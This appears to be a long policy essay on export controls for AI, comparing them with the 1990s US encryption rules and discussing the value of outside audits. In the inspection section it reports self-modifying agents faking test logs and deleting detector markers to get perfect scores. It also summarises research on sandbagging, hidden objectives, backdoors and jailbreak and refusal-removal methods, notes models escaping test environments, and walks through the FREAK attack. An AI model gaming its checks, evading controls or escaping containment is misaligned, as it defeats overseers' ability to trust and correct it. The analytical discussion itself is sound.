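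The size threshold matters most for now. ChinaTalk points out that a company could avoid it by designing a model slightly below 2 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving toward larger models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The proposed ban covers technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and disguise it from security software, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. The proposal would also require licenses for some tools that find software flaws and some agent technology for planning, tool use and cooperation among agents, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Self-modification is not itself a listed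 item, but a self-modifying scaffold could need a license if it met the thresholds for agents.

The exemptions are broad. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain or letting foreigners use a model over the internet. Companies that want to publish new weights could get an automatic license. Officials told the South China Morning Post that companies would be cleared as soon as they filed, but according to Shivam, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

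The consultation closed on November 15, and as of early December the controls still appear to be a draft. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated December 1, leaves the final scope open, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, describes a proposal. This evidence is modest because both are client notes, which can lag behind events.

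A requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on October 16 and lasts until the final list replaces it. The requirement has not stopped open releases. Within a week, a state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published models and licensed them abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

### Can restriction spread?

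Several Chinese companies became more restrictive after the proposal. The Bloomberg journalists Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The order of events suggests that the proposal influenced Alibaba but does not prove it. Alibaba had sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025 without publishing their weights, long before the draft existed. It may simply have wanted the revenue from its best model. The draft would probably also have let it publish under an automatic license. But selling access over the internet would need no license, so a cautious company had a reason to choose that while the rules were uncertain.

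The reductions in hacking ability fit the proposal more closely, since the draft would ban exports of some attack tools. But the companies had other reasons for concern. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment that AISI ran. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become capable of real harm.

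American policy may have influenced the draft. Its $10^{26}$ threshold also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the withdrawn export rule of January 2025 and a California law, and the Chinese commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. The ministry proposed licenses for model weights less than two years after it condemned the January 2025 rule as a misuse of export controls, as SHINE reported in *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports*.

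China copied a threshold, but not necessarily the motive behind it. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry gave safety reasons, including the danger that terrorists or other malicious groups could obtain attack tools and the need to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk reads the rules on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and notes that the list has recently given China leverage over countries that depend on its technology. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing that it could cut off open models, but is not doing so now.

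The displacement rate can fall below zero if restrictions spread. For example, if a restriction in one country reduces work there by 40 units, and foreign governments respond with rules that reduce work elsewhere by 10, the rate is −25 percent. No such result has appeared for AI development. China's draft would limit who receives the technology abroad, but Chinese companies could keep building it, and Alibaba still plans larger models.

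The effect on distribution could be larger. Withholding an American model limits access less if a Chinese company publishes a comparable one a few months later. If the Chinese company stops publishing too, people without official access have to wait longer or steal the weights. Startups and researchers who depend on Chinese open models would also be affected, and some might turn to developers in other countries. How often this happens will depend largely on the automatic licenses.

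### How cautious are the firms that gain?

The displacement argument usually assumes that work moves to less careful developers. This assumption has to be tested firm by firm, because developers in the same country differ a great deal in how careful they are.

The most detailed comparison concerns DeepSeek. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary of CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common methods to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

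These large differences are unlikely to be an unavoidable result of publishing weights, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model and resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the tests. But CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and its tests are more than a year old. They also cover DeepSeek, and the results may not hold for Z.ai, the company that people expected to gain from the Fable 5 suspension.

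Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. The Chinese proposal came two months later, so it cannot have prompted these precautions. Epoch AI's Firefox result later showed that the reviews had not made the model harmless.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers in its December 2025 safety index on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta received a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba received a D−. On these grades, moving work from Anthropic to Meta would reduce caution about as much as moving it to Z.ai. The index relies heavily on what companies publish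 about themselves, which favors those that write long safety documents. It also came out before the changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot.

The events of 2026 make high grades less reassuring, because they showed that a developer with better safety policies can still lose control of a system. During the summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably done more testing and disclosed more than most of their rivals, so comparing developers by the number of known incidents would be unfair to them.

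Switching can also affect the quality of the software people write with these models. The consulting company Booz Allen, which does a lot of work for the US government, reported in June 2026 that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested produced more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for that government. The result does not show that anyone designed the models to behave this way, but it matters to someone choosing a replacement for an American coding agent, especially if the replacement will rewrite its own code.

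## What happened when the United States restricted encryption code?

It is too early to judge the full effect of the 2026 AI restrictions, but an older American restriction on software is largely over. The US government limited exports of encryption programs during the 1990s and dropped most of the limits in 2000. Strong encryption spread abroad in the meantime, though many ordinary products had only weak encryption for years.

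### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The simplest attack is to try every key. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so at $s$ guesses per second, trying them all takes

$$T = \frac{2^k}{s}$$

seconds. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys per second. At that speed, a full search takes 12 seconds for a 40-bit key, nine days for a 56-bit key and about $10^{20}$ years for a 128-bit key.

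The government put encryption on the US Munitions List, so the State Department controlled its export under the same law as weapons. Before 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country. Officials wanted to keep foreign communications readable, including those of armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

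In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit encryption software if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, a feature that lets an authorized person obtain the key. Under the new rules, posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners out. The same source code needed an export license on a floppy disk but not in a printed book.

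### How PGP spread

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. A friend posted it on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and copies soon reached other countries. Programmers in New Zealand and Europe then helped write a stronger second version, which came out in 1992. It replaced Zimmermann's own cipher, which had turned out to be weak, with a Swiss one that used 128-bit keys.

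Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997, European volunteers scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program. The rules exempted print, so they had obtained the code legally. The restriction made extra, tedious work for them but did not stop them.

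### Bernstein and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. As the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) recounts, the department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to publish his academic paper, his source code and his plain English instructions. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

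In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that encryption source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most. The majority objected in particular to the power of the officials, who could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. No court could review their decision, and an application referred to the president could wait indefinitely.

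The ruling was narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as having settled that code is speech, and it did not last. The panel stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). One of the two judges in the majority also saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, as Internet Library notes. At the government's request, the court agreed to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, and it leaves open how far free speech protections limit rules on AI code today.

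The new rules, issued on January 14, 2000, loosened control over open-source encryption and let companies sell strong products to most foreign customers. The government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and required licenses to sell strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Bernstein's lawsuit was probably one reason for the change, but Congress had also been considering bills on the subject, and American companies were complaining about foreign competition.

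### Two counts of foreign products

The companies could point to a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The researchers started from an earlier database, posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines and the web. In three weeks they added 149 products missing from the December 1997 count. At least 167 of the 805 products used one of five strong ciphers. Many of the others used DES, the 56-bit American standard.

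Part of the money came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which then sold PGP. These interests do not make the count wrong, and anyone could check the products listed in the appendix.

By 2016, policymakers in the United States, Britain and other countries were debating whether to require backdoors, which are deliberate ways for police to get around encryption. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated an earlier survey to see what people could use instead of products with backdoors. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to submit products, published a draft for correction, and searched Wikipedia, app stores and GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries.

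| Count | Products from outside the US | US products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| May 1999 | 805 | Not updated | Unknown |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 63% |

*The 2016 total includes 15 products whose country the researchers could not identify.*

Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey showed that controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world" and put American companies at a disadvantage. This goes further than the survey did. Hoffman and colleagues left the causes of the growth to future research, and suggested studying the effects of the internet and online commerce alongside those of regulation. In the displacement rate's notation, their survey measured part of $R_1$, what foreigners made under the controls, but could not measure $R_0$, what they would have made without the controls.

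Comparing the two surveys doesn't reliably show how the controls affected foreign companies, because the researchers searched in different ways and the software market had changed almost completely. The number of foreign products fell by about a third after the government relaxed the controls, which might suggest that the controls had helped foreign companies, but the foreign share of all products rose, which suggests the opposite. Even the growth from 1997 to 1999 was partly because the researchers searched more thoroughly. Mexico went from one product to six because they discovered a single company, founded in 1996.

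Individual companies are better evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers offered. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program called WebSecure that gave those browsers 128-bit encryption. Without the controls, there would have been little reason to make it. Some American companies, including Sun and RSA, bought foreign encryption expertise and left it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules.

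These examples show that the controls moved some work abroad, but not how much. Foreign cryptographers were already capable. When the US government asked for designs for its next encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from other countries, and a Belgian design eventually won.

### What the controls achieved

The controls most affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets. Export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers had 40-bit encryption, so millions of people abroad had weak protection unless they went looking for something better. This lasted roughly five years, from the first widely used web encryption in 1995 until the new rules in 2000.

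According to the same study, the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software. If so, some of the harm fell on Americans, whom the rules did not restrict.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much useful information they gained from weak encryption. Schneier and colleagues argue that backdoors would drive careful criminals and terrorists to foreign products, leaving mostly innocent users with the weakened ones. The same reasoning applies to the export controls, but it probably understates their value to the agencies. Many intelligence targets are careless, and even a careful one may have to communicate with someone who uses the default encryption.

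### FREAK and Logjam

To sell one product everywhere, companies built both strong and weak encryption into the protocol that secures websites, now called TLS. A browser and a website start each connection by agreeing on which method to use. The weak methods were called export-grade ciphers, and the rules limited some of their keys to 512 bits. These keys are used in a different kind of encryption from the 40-bit keys, and an attacker breaks them by solving a mathematical problem, which is much faster than trying every key.

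American companies no longer needed export-grade ciphers after 2000, but many websites never turned them off. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website does the following:

1. The browser requests a normal connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
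2. The website sends a 512-bit key, signed to show that it is genuine.
3. The attacker passes the key along. Because of a bug, the browser accepts it even though it never asked for a weak key.
4. The attacker factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it, and can then impersonate the website.

More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the weak method. Experts had believed almost none did, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. The researchers could factor a key within hours on rented computers, and many servers reused the same key for days. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that breaking the key on the NSA's website cost about $100.

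Two months later came Logjam, which exploits a flaw in the protocol itself and works even if the browser has no such bug. It concerns Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a prime $p$ and a number $g$. The browser picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$. The website picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Both can then compute

$$g^{ab} \bmod p$$

and use it as their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out $a$ or $b$ from the numbers sent, but most of that work depends only on $p$, and many websites used the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week of computing on each of two 512-bit primes. After that, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4 percent of those offering secure connections were vulnerable, and nearly all of these used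 one of the two primes.

These studies measured how many connections attackers could have broken, not how many they did. The attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic, so Virus Bulletin considered this kind of attack more useful to governments than to ordinary criminals. Neither attack would have worked in this form without the export controls, but the controls were not the only cause. FREAK also needed a programming error, and website operators had had 15 years to remove the old ciphers. According to Adrian and colleagues, the original designers meant only the NSA to be able to break the keys, but better algorithms and faster computers made it possible for university researchers to break them too.

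### How far the comparison goes

PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but training a leading AI model takes many expensive chips, so a government that restricts the weights or the training code can also restrict the hardware. This gives AI restrictions an advantage over the encryption restrictions, but a much smaller one for scaffolds. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, ran on a single server with a model that anyone can download.

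Size makes a similar difference. At 60 lines per page, the leaked source of Claude Code would fill about 8,500 pages, so volunteers could scan a printed copy, much as they did with PGP. Printing the weights of the fairly small Qwen model behind the Mendel system would take tens of millions of pages. A smuggler would use a disk instead of paper, but large files are still easier for a developer to guard than small ones.

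The mathematics behind PGP had been public since the 1970s, so foreigners only had to write the programs. Published scaffolds can be reproduced in the same way. OpenEvolve, which implements the method described for AlphaEvolve, appeared within a week of that description. The encryption precedent therefore counts against restricting the code of a system whose method is already published. It is less relevant to methods that developers have kept secret, or to the unpublished know-how needed to train large models.

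Beyond a certain strength, improving encryption also brings no practical benefit, whereas improving AI usually does. A sound 128-bit cipher protected a message from any attacker who had to guess the key, so foreign ciphers of that strength were nearly perfect substitutes for American ones. A company whose AI model is six months behind the latest is still at a disadvantage, so a restriction that only delays others can preserve a lead. A lead matters less for preventing misuse, because a model that can carry out a particular attack is no safer when a better one exists.

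Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so the controls made millions of harmless users less safe so that the government could still read the messages of some dangerous ones. Self-modifying code does not inherently protect people, and an altered copy could search for ways to break into other people's computers. This difference favors restricting it. But defenders can use the same code to find and fix flaws, and Hugging Face has already had to use a Chinese model when American safeguards blocked its investigation.

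The harm from export-grade ciphers lasted because browsers and websites had to keep working with older software. Few people have a similar reason to keep using an outdated scaffold, so a weakened public version would probably disappear sooner. A closer parallel is a service that automatically switches to a weaker model, as Anthropic's did when it passed some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. In principle, an attacker could plant text in a program to trigger the switch, so that the weaker model checks the program for flaws.

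Encryption products came from dozens of countries in 1999, so no single government could control the supply. Most leading AI models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between the two could cover much more of the market. It would do little to restrict scaffolds, which a single programmer can write almost anywhere.

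## What is lost when outsiders cannot inspect the code?

Restricting access to code to prevent misuse also excludes people who would have found faults in it. How much this matters depends on what inspectors can learn from the code and its history that they couldn't learn from the system's answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold and tests each new version, is an unusually clear example.

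### The deleted markers

Sakana AI describes how some of the program's agents faked their tests. An agent was supposed to run a tool that checks whether its code works, but it sometimes wrote a log that looked like the output of a successful run instead. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

The researchers asked the program to fix this. They added markers that let a detector recognize faked tool use, and rewarded agents for getting a good result from the detector. In simplified form, if an agent fakes $h$ tool calls and the detector can recognize a share $c$ of them, the detector reports

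$$\hat{h} = c\,h$$

An agent can bring that number to zero by faking nothing or by making $c$ zero. Many of the program's solutions addressed the faking, but some removed the markers, which the researchers had explicitly told it not to do. One of the versions that removed them got a perfect score.

The researchers caught this because the archive holds a traceable record of every change. Someone who saw only the final agent's answers would have had the perfect score and a program that seemed to work. They might have found bugs in its code by running their own tests, but not the reason the detector had stopped reporting fakes. Even the final source code is less useful than the history, because a reader who never saw the earlier version wouldn't easily notice a missing marker, while comparing parent and child shows the deletion.

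The developers found the deletion themselves, so the case is better evidence for keeping and reading version records than for publishing them. Publication still matters because a less candid developer might not mention such a result. Zhang and colleagues made 80 new agents in a run, few enough for people to review the changes by hand. With 80,000, they would have needed software to do most of the reading, and someone would have had to check that software too.

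### What each kind of access allows

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that auditors need the last two kinds to find many faults and to explain the ones they find.

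| Access | What an inspector can do | What it would add in the marker case |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test behavior on chosen inputs, including known attacks | The agent's answers, but no view of the change to the detector |
| Weights | Also study internal activity, search for attacks efficiently and retrain the model | Very little, because the program never changed the weights |
| Code and training records | Also compare versions, check how the developer scored them and trace a fault to its cause | The deletion itself |

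Queries work well for common faults. If a fault appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs and a tester picks inputs at random, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A tester who chooses queries at random needs about 3,000 to be likely to find a fault that affects one input in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. Skilled testers do much better, unless someone has hidden the fault on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor triggered only by inputs that carry a secret digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical number of queries will find it. For some simple training methods, they also built backdoors that an inspector cannot find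 in the weights, even with the training data.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that compared levels of access more directly. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one with only query access failed. One failure is little evidence about query testing in general, and the three successful teams had an easier task because they could search training data that included documents describing the flaws.

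A later test was less encouraging about access to weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The auditors could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. Query tests failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Retraining on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability, but sometimes also raised an honest model's score.

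The third row of the table matters most for a self-modifying scaffold, because the code and the scoring are what change or get attacked. A system such as Evo², which also changes its weights, would need all three kinds of inspection after each round.

### Research that used open models

Researchers outside the large companies usually get white-box access by downloading an open-weight model. Some of what they learn also applies to closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used the internal calculations of Vicuna, a small open model, to find strings of text that made it answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models, for 88 percent of the tested requests with GPT-3.5, 54 percent with GPT-4 and 2 percent with Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

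Other work needed the weights throughout. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a direction $\hat r$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity $x$ at each step:

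$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked about as before. Developers learned how shallow their safeguards were, but anyone could now easily remove those safeguards from any open model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that is harder to remove. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and then trained models from scratch. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, although they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. The experiment required control of the training data, so an outsider could not have done it with queries or even with the finished weights.

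These examples show that outside researchers rely on open models for some important work, but not that they need every new release. The models in the first two studies were well behind the best of their time. Companies can also provide some of the same access as a service. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They did much of that work through OpenAI's paid retraining service, but they also reproduced the effect in an open Qwen model, whose internals other people could then examine.

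Public code has already corrected some impressions of scaffolds. Darzi and colleagues measured modest gains, a result that is useful to anyone estimating how dangerous self-modification is. Comparisons like theirs are much easier when the programs are public.

### Christiano's case for sharing what agents can do

In *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, then head of the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, favored publishing test tasks for language-model agents, the results, and accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this might attract investment and speed up work on agents.

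He thought the benefits would be larger, partly because he considered agents a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. When an agent breaks a task into steps and writes them out in ordinary language, people can read them, which they can't do when a single model is trained to produce the same results internally. If progress came from better scaffolds instead of larger models, people could inspect more of the system.

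Christiano's other reason was about timing. In 2023, few people had worked much on agents, so simple improvements were still available. He compared these improvements to dry tinder, because investors would fund them all within a short period once the incentives grew. He thought that finding them earlier would speed up progress at first but slow it later, so there would be fewer surprises when models were stronger. He also expected public knowledge of what agents can do to help governments and companies prepare.

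Three years later, the timing argument is weaker because companies now spend heavily on agents and have used up many of the easy improvements. The legibility argument has also weakened for self-modifying scaffolds. Their code is still readable, but an agent that fakes a log or deletes a marker produces readable text that is misleading. The argument for publishing test results remains stronger, and it doesn't require anyone to release the search code, so a developer could accept Christiano's position and still withhold the program.

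### METR's study of Anthropic

The evaluation team at Christiano's organization later became METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine material that the company would not publish, which tested whether invited inspectors can replace public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

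The inspectors wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- test scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training efficiency and computing use
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- the volume of code and the amount spent on running AI agents
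- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI did without help
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. The main measurement was a ratio of two growth rates on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

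$$a = \frac{\text{points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

METR estimated $a$ at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The index might also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

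METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By that guess, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and a person who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for them to run.

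This study gave the public information it could not have got from released models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. Anthropic's public account was also less alarming than its private one. Brinsa recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

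The small difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the inspectors agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, sixteen weeks later.

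### The dispute over the redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

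Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is Bostrom's argument about a leader's shrinking lead, applied to evidence instead of code. The argument is plausible, but a company about to sell shares to the public would want it to be true, and outsiders cannot judge how useful the missing pages would be to a rival.

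Some critics thought the published evidence was too thin. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, describes objections from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Between them, they criticized a lack of rigor, largely because of the redactions, and suggested that Anthropic's progress came from spending on computing, which was growing even faster. Both work for Anthropic's competitors, but readers can assess their objections without trusting them.

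METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Hyperdimensional answers that researchers also use a lot of computing to run finished models, which write software, design experiments and generate training data. METR's staff could examine whether this explained the acceleration because they had records of Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but readers of the public version cannot see how well they did so.

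Computing that runs AI researchers is part of how AI speeds up the work, so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion. But an acceleration that depends on Anthropic buying ever more computing will slow down when money or chips run short, whereas one that comes from better ideas may not. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks. The redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks, so other experts cannot check it for mistakes.

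### How much would outsiders find?

People who favor restriction can point out that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will read it. OpenSSL, an open-source library that protected much of the web, contained the Heartbleed flaw for two years before researchers found it in 2014. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in a widely used compression program, xz Utils, because his logins were taking half a second too long. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged download but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

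Self-modifying programs may get even less attention, because they produce much code that no person wrote or fully understands. AI tools can now do some of the reading cheaply, but they also do it for attackers, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes.

Still, Freund didn't need permission to investigate. Once the delay made him suspicious, he could trace it through public source code and warn everyone within days. One such person among a public program's users is enough, and nobody has to identify that person in advance. The long life of Heartbleed shows that public code can go unchecked for years, but not that a few readers chosen by the developer would have found the flaw sooner.

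Another reply is that released weights cannot be recalled when someone finds a fault in them, whereas a company running a closed model can correct it for every user at once. Published data cannot be recalled either. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train image generators. The organization behind it withdrew the collection and later issued a cleaned version, but it could not remove the copies people had already made or undo the training of existing models.

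Thiel could do this work only because the collection was public. If a company had held the same material in private training data, he could not have looked for it, and the company could have corrected the fault only if its own staff had found it. Studying faults in open models can also reveal faults in closed ones, as with the attack strings from Vicuna. The reply is strongest when the fault is a dangerous ability, since a warning doesn't stop someone who wants to use it. Even willing users may have trouble installing a repair to a self-modifying scaffold, because their copies will have rewritten the code the repair is meant to change.

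Invited inspectors can see material that developers would not normally release even if they published a scaffold or weights. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and read a draft of an internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version. Outsiders could not have obtained those documents by downloading a model. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes they had discussed.

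When code is public, outsiders can check one another's findings. In an invited inspection, the developer chooses the inspectors, can refuse particular requests and may decide what they can publish. Anthropic did not control the conclusions of METR's inspection, and METR publicly criticized the company. But readers still had to rely on METR's judgment about most of the strongest evidence, a situation METR itself considered far from ideal. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the complete report, which would let a second group check it without revealing the details to rivals.

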